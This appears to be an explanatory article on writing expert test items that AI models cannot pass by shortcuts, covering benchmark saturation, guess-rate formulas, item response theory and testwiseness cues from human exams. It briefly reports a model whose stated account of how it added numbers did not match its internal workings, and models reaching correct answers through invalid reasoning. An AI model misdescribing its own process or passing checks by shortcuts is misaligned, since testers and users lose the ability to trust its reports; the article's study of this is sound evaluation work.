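# Designing Expert Evaluation Items That Resist Shortcut Solutions by AI Models

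## Test items and what a score on them is meant to show

Companies that build AI models, and the outside groups that check their claims, learn much of what a model can do by asking it questions whose answers they already know. An *item* is one such question, together with its accepted answer and scoring rule. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items that testers use to compare models. Expert items are problems in physics, chemistry or mathematics that a person would normally need years of training to answer. When a model gets one right, testers take this as evidence that it can do the reasoning a specialist would.

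That evidence is weaker when a model can reach the accepted answer without the reasoning, for example because the wording of the options gives it away or because the answer is an easy number to guess. Such a route is a *shortcut*. Designing items that resist shortcuts means choosing questions, answers and scoring rules so that these routes fail. People who write exams for other people have worked on this problem far longer than AI researchers have.

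### The parts of an item

One possible item is the question "In how many ways can six people sit around a round table, if seatings that differ only by a rotation count as the same?", with the options 36, 60, 120 and 720.

The question is the *stem*. The *key*, the answer that earns the mark, is 120. Fixing one person's chair removes the rotations, and the other five people can then sit in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways. The remaining options are *distractors*. Two come from real mistakes. A solver who forgets about rotations gets 720, and one who accounts for rotations but also treats mirror images as the same gets 60. The third, 36, is six times six and is a weak distractor. The *scoring rule* gives one point for 120 and nothing for any other answer.

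### Answer formats, and the tests that use them

The best-known multiple-choice expert test is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions from late 2023. Specialists wrote the questions and then tried one another's to make sure that, for example, a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset that the test's makers picked for quality.

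Without its options, the seating problem becomes a short-answer item, and the solver has to produce 120 unaided. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly competition for strong US high-school students, uses short-answer items whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI compiled from questions across the academic disciplines, mixes short-answer and multiple-choice items. An answer in words or symbols can be right in more than one form, so the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, uses another language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the key.

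In a third format, the model writes a program. The seating item could require code that returns the count for a table of any size, and a machine would run the code and compare its output with the right numbers. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems from the research group Epoch AI, also requires code. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model must submit a Python function that takes no inputs and returns a single object, often a whole number, and it receives one point or none. Most of the items are therefore effectively short-answer items.

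The last type of item is the proof. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, entrants write complete proofs for six problems and judges mark them. Software can also mark a proof by checking every step, if the solver writes it in a formal language such as Lean.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the question. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that declines to answer some scientific questions as a precaution against misuse. The testing firm Vals AI passed the declined questions to another Anthropic model and got a score of 93 percent on GPQA Diamond. Counting the declined questions as failures instead brought the score below 60 percent, though the model's knowledge of chemistry was the same.

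### From answers to an ability

The ability that a test is meant to measure is its *construct*. Testers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from right and wrong answers. For the seating item, the construct might be skill at counting arrangements that have a symmetry, and the *intended reasoning* is any sound argument that deals with the rotations, such as dividing 720 by 6 or fixing one person's seat. A solver who picks 120 because it looks about the right size gets the same point without dealing with the rotations at all.

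Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI discussed how much to infer from a benchmark score on the organization's podcast. Burnham, who leads its work on benchmarks, defended a modest reading. He argued that a model that solves GPQA can solve other self-contained graduate-level science problems, unless someone cheated by training it on the test, and he left any further conclusions to listeners. Adamczewski was less comfortable. Told in 2020 that AI would one day answer questions like GPQA's, Adamczewski would have predicted far larger economic effects than those seen when models were scoring around 50 percent.

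They disagree about the later steps, from answering exam questions to being useful in a laboratory. Both accept the first step, which is where shortcuts do their damage. A model that has learned to pick up hints in the wording of answer options will do well on further questions with the same kind of options, so Burnham's modest reading technically holds. But the model may do badly when a working chemist gives it the same problem without options.

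In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected published results on 52 benchmarks for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that scores often drop when a new, harder benchmark is introduced in an area where models had been doing well. They suspect that some of what looks like reasoning ability depends on how a benchmark is built and on what was in the models' training data. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the drop can't confirm it, because scores would also fall on a harder test if the ability were entirely real, which Deveci and Ataman acknowledge is possible. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the test items.

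### Why the answers are short

Test items don't always ask for the argument, even though a bare answer reveals so little, mostly because arguments take so much work to mark. Burnham said on the podcast that at the IMO, two judges mark every solution from a long rubric, revise the rubric when unexpected solutions turn up, and argue over the result. That is feasible once a year, but a benchmark may hold a thousand items or more, and testers rerun it for every new model, often several times. Adamczewski thought human grading on that scale would historically have been "ludicrous".

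Requiring a formal proof means that no human has to grade it, but the solver has to do more work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's well-known geometry problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the formal version, written in Lean, took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite.

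A short answer avoids both problems. Software can instantly compare it with the answer key, applying the same standard to every model and leaving nothing for markers to disagree about. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists automatic checking as one reason few fields test reasoning as clearly as mathematics does.

Short-answer items are easier to grade because the scoring rule checks only the final answer and ignores the reasoning. A correct answer therefore gets the same score whether it came from ten pages of careful work or a lucky guess. The features that make an answer easy to check (a single value, a standard form, a small range) also make it easier to reach without the intended reasoning. For example, an AIME answer is one of a thousand numbers, and a multiple-choice answer is usually one of four or five letters.

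### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Testers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Most of the classic reasoning tests are saturated by that standard. Deveci and Ataman used a lower threshold of 80 percent and found in late 2025 that models had scored above it on 27 of the 52 benchmarks they studied. Of the other 25, 60 percent were less than a year old.

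GPQA Diamond is the clearest case of a saturated test. In the comparison accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 96.0 percent, and five rivals and predecessors scored between 92 and 96. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its model-ranking index because it considered the test saturated. When the firm released version 4.0 of the index in January, VentureBeat reported that it had removed AIME and two other tests that companies often cite in their marketing.

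Scores on Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, with 43 problems, rose quickly in 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10 percent at the start of the year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 percent, though Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. By mid-September, AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

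OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, so a leak could have inflated that last score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that the company had access to and 55 percent of those that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what one would expect from a leak. On the easier Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the figures don't show a leak or rule one out.

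Models have more room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in October with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 68 percent, with 78 percent on the reasoning half and 58 percent on the knowledge half. So even here, a good part of the remaining difficulty is in knowing obscure things.

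In 2025, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Google's solutions, submitted anonymously, earned a gold medal score.

Classic reasoning benchmarks had four properties: the tasks were text only, an expert could finish one within hours, they were easy to grade, and human experts did them better than the models. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Burnham argues that designers must now give up at least one of these properties, which takes more time and money but leaves plenty to measure.

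The requirement that designers can most easily drop is that items use only text. Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of an IKEA kit, gave models the manual and asked at which step each part is first used. The top models scored about 40 percent on this task, which seems to take a person well under half an hour. For longer tasks, Burnham suggests many games in a row of a card game such as *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a player should improve from one game to the next. Designers who accept tasks that are hard to grade can enter AI work in contests that people already judge, as happened at the IMO.

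Designers who don't require humans to outperform AI on their items can use problems that nobody has solved. In September, Epoch AI tested models on 68 open Erdős problems, each to be settled by a Lean proof on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other leading models settled none.

Burnham was writing about difficulty, and these four approaches differ greatly in how well they prevent shortcuts. The answer to the furniture question is a step number from a manual, so a model could guess it or narrow it down like any other small whole number. The Erdős problems are more resistant because a model that correctly guesses whether a conjecture is true gets no credit without a proof. Artificial Analysis has moved somewhat away from guessable answers. None of the nine tests in its current index is listed as multiple choice, though three, with 35 percent of the weight, still rely mainly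 on short answers.

### What a high score leaves open

Shortcuts are still a concern when models score well. When the best models scored 40 percent on a test, a few points from lucky guesses made little difference to anyone's opinion of them. When they score 96 percent, either they can do graduate-level science problems, or many of the items can be answered without the science, or both are partly true. Blind guessing among four options gets a quarter of the items right, so it can't explain 96 percent, but guessing with the help of hints can do much better than a quarter.

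A machine-checked proof of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades shows that models can reason. But a model that can reason will still take an easier route if an item has one, and the item then measures something other than reasoning.

Scores from single attempts can also overstate a model's ability for reasons other than shortcuts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, in groups of four closely related questions. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the related questions. The drop shows that a near-perfect score on single attempts can hide inconsistent performance, but it doesn't prove that the models were taking shortcuts, because most of the wrong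 answers came from misreading pictures.

Burnham wants to keep using reasoning tests because AI systems still fail at long real-world jobs, and somebody has to find out why. One possible cause is that the systems can't reason through the problems they meet along the way. An engineer who sees a score of 96 percent on a reasoning test will probably rule out that cause. If shortcuts produced part of that score, the engineer will then look for the fault in the wrong place.

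## What makes a route to the right answer a shortcut

Testers must define a shortcut before they can say how much of a score came from shortcuts. A route to the correct answer that skips the intended reasoning is a shortcut only if some feature of the item, such as its options, its wording or the form of its answer, makes that route succeed more often than a blind guess.

The item about seating six people at a round table, with the options 36, 60, 120 and 720, contains a shortcut. Examiners often make distractors by altering the correct answer, so the option most closely related to the others is likely to be correct. Here that option is 120, which is twice 60 and a sixth of 720. A solver can notice this without considering rotations.

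### What a shortcut is not

Another solver might seat the people one at a time. After the first person sits down, the second can join the circle in only one way, the third has two gaps to choose from, the fourth has three, and so on up to five for the sixth. Multiplying these numbers gives 120. This method accounts for rotations correctly, so it is a valid solution even if the item's author never thought of it. Maddox and Zumbo (2026), who reviewed decades of writing on odd test responses, argue that designers should study such responses for what they reveal about the test instead of just detecting and removing them.

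A solver who picks 120 at random hasn't found a route, because nothing about the item made 120 more likely than 36. Luck can be hard to recognize, though. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is the sum of two numbers. An invalid solution found the wrong pair but still earned the mark, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. In another example, a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get −827, and on the next line gave the correct answer, 73. A reader can't tell whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out in a way it didn't write down.

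Remembering the answer to an item also bypasses the reasoning, but this happens because of the solver's history, not the item's design. Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that an established intelligence test can be valid for people but not for a language model that was trained on its questions. Replacing the item with a new one of the same design would fix that problem, but it would not remove a shortcut, because the new item would have the same flaw.

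Unlike a shortcut, which lets solvers without the ability pass, an error in the answer key causes solvers who have the ability to fail. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose key was incorrect or made no physical sense. They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would lose the mark regardless of how well it reasoned.

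### What a right answer is evidence for

Shortcuts matter because of what testers do with scores. The argument is short:

1. Testers use a score to infer an ability.
2. A right answer supports that inference only so far as a solver without the ability would have missed the item.
3. So what a right answer shows depends on the *guess rate*, the probability that a solver who has not done the intended reasoning still gives the key.

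Researchers often skip the inference in the first premise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they tend to report benchmark results as if these were general capabilities.

To put the second premise in numbers, suppose that solvers with the ability get an item right 90 percent of the time and solvers without it 2 percent of the time. The *likelihood ratio* is 90 / 2 = 45, so a right answer makes the odds that the solver has the ability 45 times higher. If a shortcut lets solvers without the ability get the item right 40 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 90 / 40 = 2.25.

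A tester might start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model has the ability. A right answer on the item with the 2 percent guess rate should raise that chance to about 92 percent. A right answer on the item with the 40 percent guess rate should raise it only to 36 percent, so the tester should still think the model probably lacks the ability.

Five right answers in a row on items with a ratio of 2.25 would together be stronger evidence than one right answer on an item with a ratio of 45, but only if getting one item right doesn't make a solver without the ability more likely to get the next one right. Blind guessing meets this condition, but a shortcut doesn't, because it keeps working wherever the same feature appears. A thousand items with the same flaw may therefore provide little more evidence than a handful.

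Designers can make blind guessing hopeless by requiring a long, exact answer. A mathematician who wrote problems for the hardest tier of FrontierMath recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. But the guess rate also includes correct answers reached by any shortcut, and a long number gives no protection if a simple computer search can find it.

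### A simple model of guessing

Let *a* be the share of items that a model answers by the intended reasoning, *g* the guess rate on the remaining items, and *s* the expected score. Then

s = a + (1 − a)g.

Solving for the share gives

a = (s − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose a model can reason its way through 20 percent of the items and guesses on the rest. With a guess rate of 0.01, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.208, which is close to the 20 percent it can solve. With a guess rate of 0.40, it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52 and looks two and a half times as capable.

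A tester who knows that the guess rate is 0.40 can recover the 20 percent from the score of 0.52. A tester who assumes blind guessing among four options will use 0.25 instead and get 36 percent. Rankings can also be wrong. A second model that reasons through 30 percent of the items but has a guess rate of only 0.25 scores 0.475, so it ranks below the first model even though it reasons through more of the items.

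Very high scores are harder to attribute to guessing. If a model scores 96 percent but reasons through only half of the items, its guess rate on the other half must be 92 percent. If its guess rate is 40 percent, then by the formula it reasons through 93 percent of the items.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- The model either does the reasoning and gets the key, or doesn't and guesses. This leaves out a solver who reasons well but sometimes slips, as in the 90 percent example, and one who knows enough chemistry to rule out two options and then tosses a coin.
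- The model uses the intended reasoning whenever it can, even if the item offers an easier route. If it takes the easier route, the formula overstates how much reasoning produced the score.
- One guess rate applies to all the items that the model can't do, although real items differ.
- Every key is correct.

The tester also needs to know the guess rate, which can't be determined from the score alone. For human exams, one way to estimate it is to test people who are unlikely to have the ability. *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates* describes how researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill gave real medical-school exam items to staff in the university's Office of Medical Education. An equivalent group of AI models is hard to find, because a model too weak to do the science is probably also worse at exploiting hints.

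Exam designers often use a finer model, the *three-parameter logistic model*. It gives the probability that a particular solver gets a particular item right:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(k(θ − b)).

In this formula, θ is the solver's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and k (usually written *a*) measures how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The *guessing parameter*, c, is the chance that a solver with almost no ability answers correctly. When a solver's ability equals the item's difficulty, σ is one half, so the chance of a right answer is 62.5 percent if c is 0.25 and 50.5 percent if c is 0.01.

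The structure is the same as in the simple formula, with σ in place of *a* and c in place of *g*. The advantage is that researchers can estimate a separate c for each item from many solvers' answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies the model to language models this way and interprets c as success by chance or without the relevant knowledge.

For language models, calling c the "guessing parameter" may mislead. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that c may reflect memorized answers, learned rules of thumb or the way testers phrase their prompts, rather than random guessing. A high c therefore shows that weak models get the item right, but finding out how they do so takes further investigation.

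### Construct-irrelevant variance and shortcut learning

Specialists in human testing use a broader term, *construct-irrelevant variance*, for differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being measured. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two forms of it. Irrelevant difficulty makes some scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge contains so much hard text that poor readers fail it. Irrelevant easiness makes some scores too high, either because clues in an item's wording or format give the answer away or because some people already know the material, as when a musician gets a familiar piece in a sight-reading exam.

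A shortcut is a source of irrelevant easiness, as when students answer SAT reading questions without seeing the passages. Messick admitted that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". For example, the ability to explain mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of a broader ability that includes communication.

Machine learning researchers describe the same problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's example, the researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes.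 It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

Their definition depends on where a rule stops working, so applying it doesn't require looking inside the network. It also suggests a practical way to check test items by changing the suspicious feature, leaving the necessary reasoning as it was, and seeing whether the solver still gets the right answer. They conceded that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Counting white pixels would also separate the larger stars from the smaller moons, and only human expectations make shape the right criterion.

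Neural networks in 2020 mostly learned shortcuts from patterns in their training data. A current language model can also work out a shortcut while answering a question, by reasoning about what the examiner probably had in mind. Later work on benchmarks has therefore focused on which conclusions a score can support. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and argue that each conclusion drawn from its scores needs its own assumptions.

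Even if a model used a shortcut, its score can still support the conclusion that it will do equally well on new items of the same kind. That conclusion mainly requires that the items are a fair sample, that there are enough of them and that the model hasn't trained on them. This is why Greg Burnham's modest reading of GPQA scores can hold despite a shortcut. But a shortcut undermines the conclusions that the model will do well on other tests or has the ability in general. Those conclusions require that the model's performance holds up when the format changes and that the items capture what matters about the task.

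### Hard cases

Suppose solvers must choose how long a satellite 400 kilometers above the Earth takes to complete an orbit from four options: 9 minutes, 92 minutes, 15 hours and 9 days. A solver who remembers that such satellites travel at about 8 kilometers per second, and that one orbit is a little over 40,000 kilometers, gets roughly an hour and a half and can eliminate the other options. This is the intended reasoning if the item is meant to test a feel for physical quantities, but it is a shortcut if the item is meant to show that the solver can derive the period from the law of gravitation. The shortcut works because the options are so widely spaced. Options of 86, 89, 92 and 95 minutes would have required the calculation.

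Some tests measure the ability to use such estimates. *SenseMath* (2026) tests whether models can identify calculations that have a numerical shortcut. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, answered yes every time, so it got all the strong-shortcut problems right and all the control problems wrong. Estimating well includes recognizing when an estimate is safe, and an item can't test for that if a rough guess happens to give the right answer.

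Exhaustive computer search is another borderline case. A program can list all 720 ways to put six people in six chairs, count those that differ only by a rotation as one, and return 120. The programmer has to specify when two seatings count as the same, which is a good part of the intended reasoning, but the program works without a counting argument. If testers want one, they can ask about 60 people, for whom the answer has 81 digits and no computer could list the seatings. A solver could still run the program on small tables and extend the pattern, which is known as engineer's induction.

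A correct conjecture is valuable in mathematics even without a proof, and finding one takes skill. It is fair evidence that a model is good at finding true statements, if that is all testers claim. But when they claim that the model can prove those statements, a model that offers only a conjecture has skipped the intended reasoning.

Many solvers will remember that *n* people can sit around a table in (*n* − 1)! ways, and will get 120 for six people by substituting into the formula. Experts aren't expected to prove every theorem they use, but they also know when a theorem applies. If the item instead asks about six different beads on a ring that can be turned over, the answer is 60 because mirror images count as the same arrangement, but a solver who has only memorized the formula will still say 120. So citing a theorem is legitimate if the construct is applying known results and the item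 requires the solver to recognize that the theorem applies.

### Does the route matter if the answer is right?

The case for judging models only by their answers begins with these examples. Eliminating bad candidates and forming conjectures are real skills that scientists use, and it seems unfair to deny a model credit for them. The phrase "intended reasoning" may also favor human methods. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves problems differently from people. The paper describes a network that learned a general but inhuman way of adding numbers, and counts that network as competent at addition. It still judges competence by whether the model's strategy is robust and works in general, rather than by answers alone.

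That standard can be hard to apply, as it is with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced the model's internal workings as it added 36 and 59. The model combined features that did some addition with others that worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the digit-carrying method taught in school. The paper calls the lookup table a shortcut, but if the combined method works for all numbers of that size, that label seems more like mechanistic chauvinism. Either way, the model's explanation was wrong, so testers can't rely on asking a model which route it took.

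The opposing case starts from the fact that people use scores to predict how a model will do at work such as planning an experiment or judging whether a chemical process is safe, where there is no short answer to check and someone has to rely on the model's argument. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and argued that for many abilities the process is as important as the answer. Yet 81 percent of those benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching of answers, 41 percent relied on it alone, and only 53 percent came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

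This matters because models in 2024 and early 2025 often reached right answers without sound arguments. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from olympiad shortlists. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's was never correct.

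Newer models do much better, at least in physics. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 of the questions they had reviewed. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16 percent) contained a false step. This is only a rough measure of how many arguments failed, because it includes slips that didn't affect the result and leaves out plausible steps that the model didn't justify. The two studies also used different subjects and standards, so comparing their percentages doesn't show how much models have improved.

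Much of the disagreement goes away once testers say what they want to predict. Messick made a similar point about reading skill, which is irrelevant to a test of subject knowledge but relevant to predicting success in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge. Picking the option that most resembles the others is a useful skill if the aim is to predict scores on other multiple-choice exams, but it is useless in a laboratory, where problems don't come with four options that are guaranteed to include the right answer. Researchers can still use estimation and computer search in a laboratory, so testers have good reason to give credit for those methods unless they specifically want to measure a different one.

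Whether conjecture counts as a shortcut is harder to decide. A mathematician can do a lot with a model's conjecture if it is labeled as one, but mistaking it for proof is risky. On a short-answer item, an answer gets the same mark whether it is presented as a guess or as proved.

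## Testwiseness in human test-takers and the rules written against it

Long before language models existed, examiners knew that some candidates score higher than their knowledge deserves. Cronbach suggested in 1946 that people can learn a systematic way of taking tests that raises their scores in this way. This skill at using the features of a test to gain marks, apart from knowledge of its subject, is called *testwiseness*. Researchers have since spent decades identifying the features that testwise candidates use, and exam boards have turned much of this research into rules for writing items.

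### The 1965 outline

Most later work starts from an outline that Millman, Bishop and Ebel published in 1965. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) reprints it in full. The outline separates strategies that work on any test with fixed answers from those that work only because of the habits of a particular test-writer or the purpose of a particular test.

Much of the first group is advice any teacher might give. Candidates should read the directions carefully, work quickly, keep to a schedule, mark items they can't answer quickly and return to them later, and check for slips. They should also use any spare time to reconsider their answers, which is better advice than most students believe. Nguyen describes studies in which researchers looked for erasure marks on answer sheets and found that by changing answers, students gained two to three points for every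 point they lost.

Whether to guess depends on the scoring rule. If wrong answers cost nothing, a candidate should always guess. Some tests subtract marks for wrong answers so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. With five options, the right penalty is a quarter of a point:

1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.

But a candidate who can rule out a single option is now guessing among four, and expects to gain

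1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

of a point per item. So the outline recommends guessing even under a penalty, provided that the candidate can eliminate enough options to profit from it.

The last part of the first group is deduction from the options. If only one option can be right, candidates can rule out any two that imply each other. If two options contradict each other, at most one can be right. Candidates can also use information from other items in the same test.

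The second group requires the candidate to reason about the examiner. The candidate may have to judge how sophisticated an answer the examiner expects. A physicist asked "How many states of matter are there?" on a school quiz should answer three, despite knowing of several more. The candidate may also notice that this examiner tends to make the correct answer longer than the distractors, or to put it in the middle of the list.

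Deducing the answer from the options and using cues are shortcuts, because both can lead to the key without the intended reasoning. Managing time and avoiding slips, by contrast, only help candidates show an ability they have. A chemist who overlooks the word "not" in a question, for example, loses the mark for a reason unrelated to chemistry.

Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined testwiseness as logically independent of knowledge of the subject. Nguyen objects that several of their deductive strategies require some of that knowledge, because a candidate can't eliminate options "known to be incorrect" without knowing something about the subject. Nguyen guesses that strategies matter most to candidates who know part of the material. Those who know the answer don't need strategies, and those who know nothing can do little but pick at random. If that is right, strategies are a particular problem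 for expert items, which are meant to distinguish experts from solvers with partial knowledge.

### The main cues

Examiners take more care over the right answer than over the wrong ones, and this often shows in the length. Suppose an item asks why bread dough rises:

- (a) It gets warm.
- (b) Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps.
- (c) The salt expands.
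- (d) Flour soaks up air.

Someone who has never baked should pick (b). *Multiple-Choice-Item Formats*, part of a guide for item writers at the US National Board of Medical Examiners, attributes this kind of clue to teachers' habit of adding caveats and explanations to the right answer, as they would in class.

Grammar can give the key away for the same reason, because the writer may have read the stem with the key but never with the distractors. The stem "The instrument that measures air pressure is a" fits "barometer" but not "anemometer", "odometer" or "ammeter", which all need "an".

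The key may also repeat a word from the stem. If a question asks which instrument records seismic waves, and the options are a spectrometer, a seismograph, a theodolite and a galvanometer, a solver can find the answer by matching the first syllables. The medical guide notes that the repetition can be harder to see, as when the stem mentions bone pain and the key begins with "osteo-".

Absolute terms usually mark a distractor. Suppose a question on antibiotics has these options: they always cure pneumonia, they never cause side effects, they can kill some bacteria, and they work on all viruses. Few absolute claims in medicine are true, so the cautious third option is the best guess. The guide notes that this cue arises only when the options are whole claims. A focused question with short options leaves no room for words like "always".

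Test-takers can also use the logical relations between options to rule some out. "When you heat a gas in a sealed, rigid container, its pressure" might have the endings "rises", "falls", "stays the same", "depends on the color of the container" and "becomes impossible to measure". The first three cover every possibility, so one of them must be right, and the item effectively has three options instead of five. Writers tend to add the last two only because they need five. Test-takers can also rule out an option that implies another. If the options for how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth include "less than a minute" and "less than ten seconds", the second can't be the only right answer, because whenever it is true the first is true as well.

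*Convergence* is the least obvious of these cues. In an item about which two gases make up most of dry air, the choices are nitrogen and oxygen, nitrogen and argon, nitrogen and carbon dioxide, or helium and oxygen. Nitrogen appears three times, oxygen twice and every other gas once, so the correct answer, nitrogen and oxygen, has the most in common with the other options. The same cue revealed that the answer was 120 in the item about seating six people at a round table.

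One item can also reveal the answer to another. If item 4 is "In which year did Mendeleev publish his periodic table?" and item 19 begins "When Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869", a candidate who reads the whole paper can answer item 4 without knowing the date beforehand. Each item may be sound on its own, so a reviewer who looks at one item at a time won't find the flaw.

### How much the cues are worth

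Following cues can raise a student's score substantially on the exams that college teachers write for their own students. Nguyen reports a 1984 study in which Brozo, Schmelzer and Spires examined 1,220 items from 43 undergraduate exams at five colleges and universities. They found a cue in 44 percent of the items, and following the cue led to the correct answer in 70 percent of those. A student who knew nothing of the subject but followed every cue would therefore get about 31 percent of all the items right from cues alone. If every item had four options, guessing on the items without cues would add another 14 percent, for a total of 45 percent, compared with 25 percent from blind guessing. The most common cue was an option directly opposite to the correct answer, and the most reliable was a key word shared by the stem and the correct answer.

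Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, collected comments from seventh-graders on a test made to illustrate faulty items. The students were proficient at working out answers from clues in the items. Comments from their teachers suggested that the teachers were unaware of providing such clues.

Measuring testwiseness requires a test with deliberately flawed items. Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, wrote two such tests with medical content. Each had 24 items, four for each of six cues: similar options, an option broad enough to include the others, one item giving away the answer to another, convergence, a correct answer longer than the other options, and a word shared by the stem and the correct answer. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64.1 percent on one test and 65.7 percent on the other.

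Some of those right answers may have come from knowing medicine, though new students wouldn't have known much of it. Nursing and medical students improved significantly on the tests after lessons in test-taking, which is better evidence that the tests measure testwiseness. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68, so students who did well on one set of flawed items usually did well on the other. Harvill remained unsure whether the convergence items belonged in the test.

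Professional tests are harder to exploit. In a 1977 study that Nguyen describes, Flynn and Anderson taught undergraduates to use four cues (opposite options, length, words like "always", and resemblance to the stem) and then gave them standardized tests of ability and achievement. The training didn't raise their scores, probably because the tests had been tried out on other groups of students over the years and contained few such cues, but Flynn and Anderson don't seem to have checked. The students they had classed as testwise beforehand still did better than the rest, perhaps because they used other strategies or were simply stronger students.

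Nguyen found in an earlier data set that people who reported choosing answers by length or position did worse on a test of analytical reasoning, with a correlation of −0.23. The correlation can't show whether the strategy misled them or whether weaker candidates fall back on it more often.

Convergence may be the one cue that careful editing doesn't remove. Smith reported in 1982 that high-school students trained to look for what the options had in common gained an average of 39 points, adjusted for their earlier scores, on the verbal part of the SAT, the US college-entrance exam, which scores each part from 200 to 800. Their mathematics scores didn't change. A good distractor has to be plausible, and the easiest way to make one is to keep most of the key and alter the rest, so a writer who follows the usual advice can create this cue. This is only one training study, and Harvill's doubts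 about convergence items are a reason not to rely on it too heavily, but it suggests that an item can look flawless to an editor and still contain a cue to the answer.

### Reading questions without the reading

The largest argument about shortcuts in human testing concerned the SAT's reading section, in which students read a passage and answer several multiple-choice questions about it. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students, in which those who saw the questions without the passages scored well above chance. One group of 28 averaged 46.6 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from blind guessing among five options.

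Suppose a student gets 70 percent on the section. With a guess rate of 0.20, the share of questions the student answered by understanding the passage would be (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 63 percent. With a guess rate of 0.466, it would be about 44 percent. The first figure is certainly too high, but the second is probably too low, because a student who can't follow a passage is probably also worse than an average college student at answering the questions without it.

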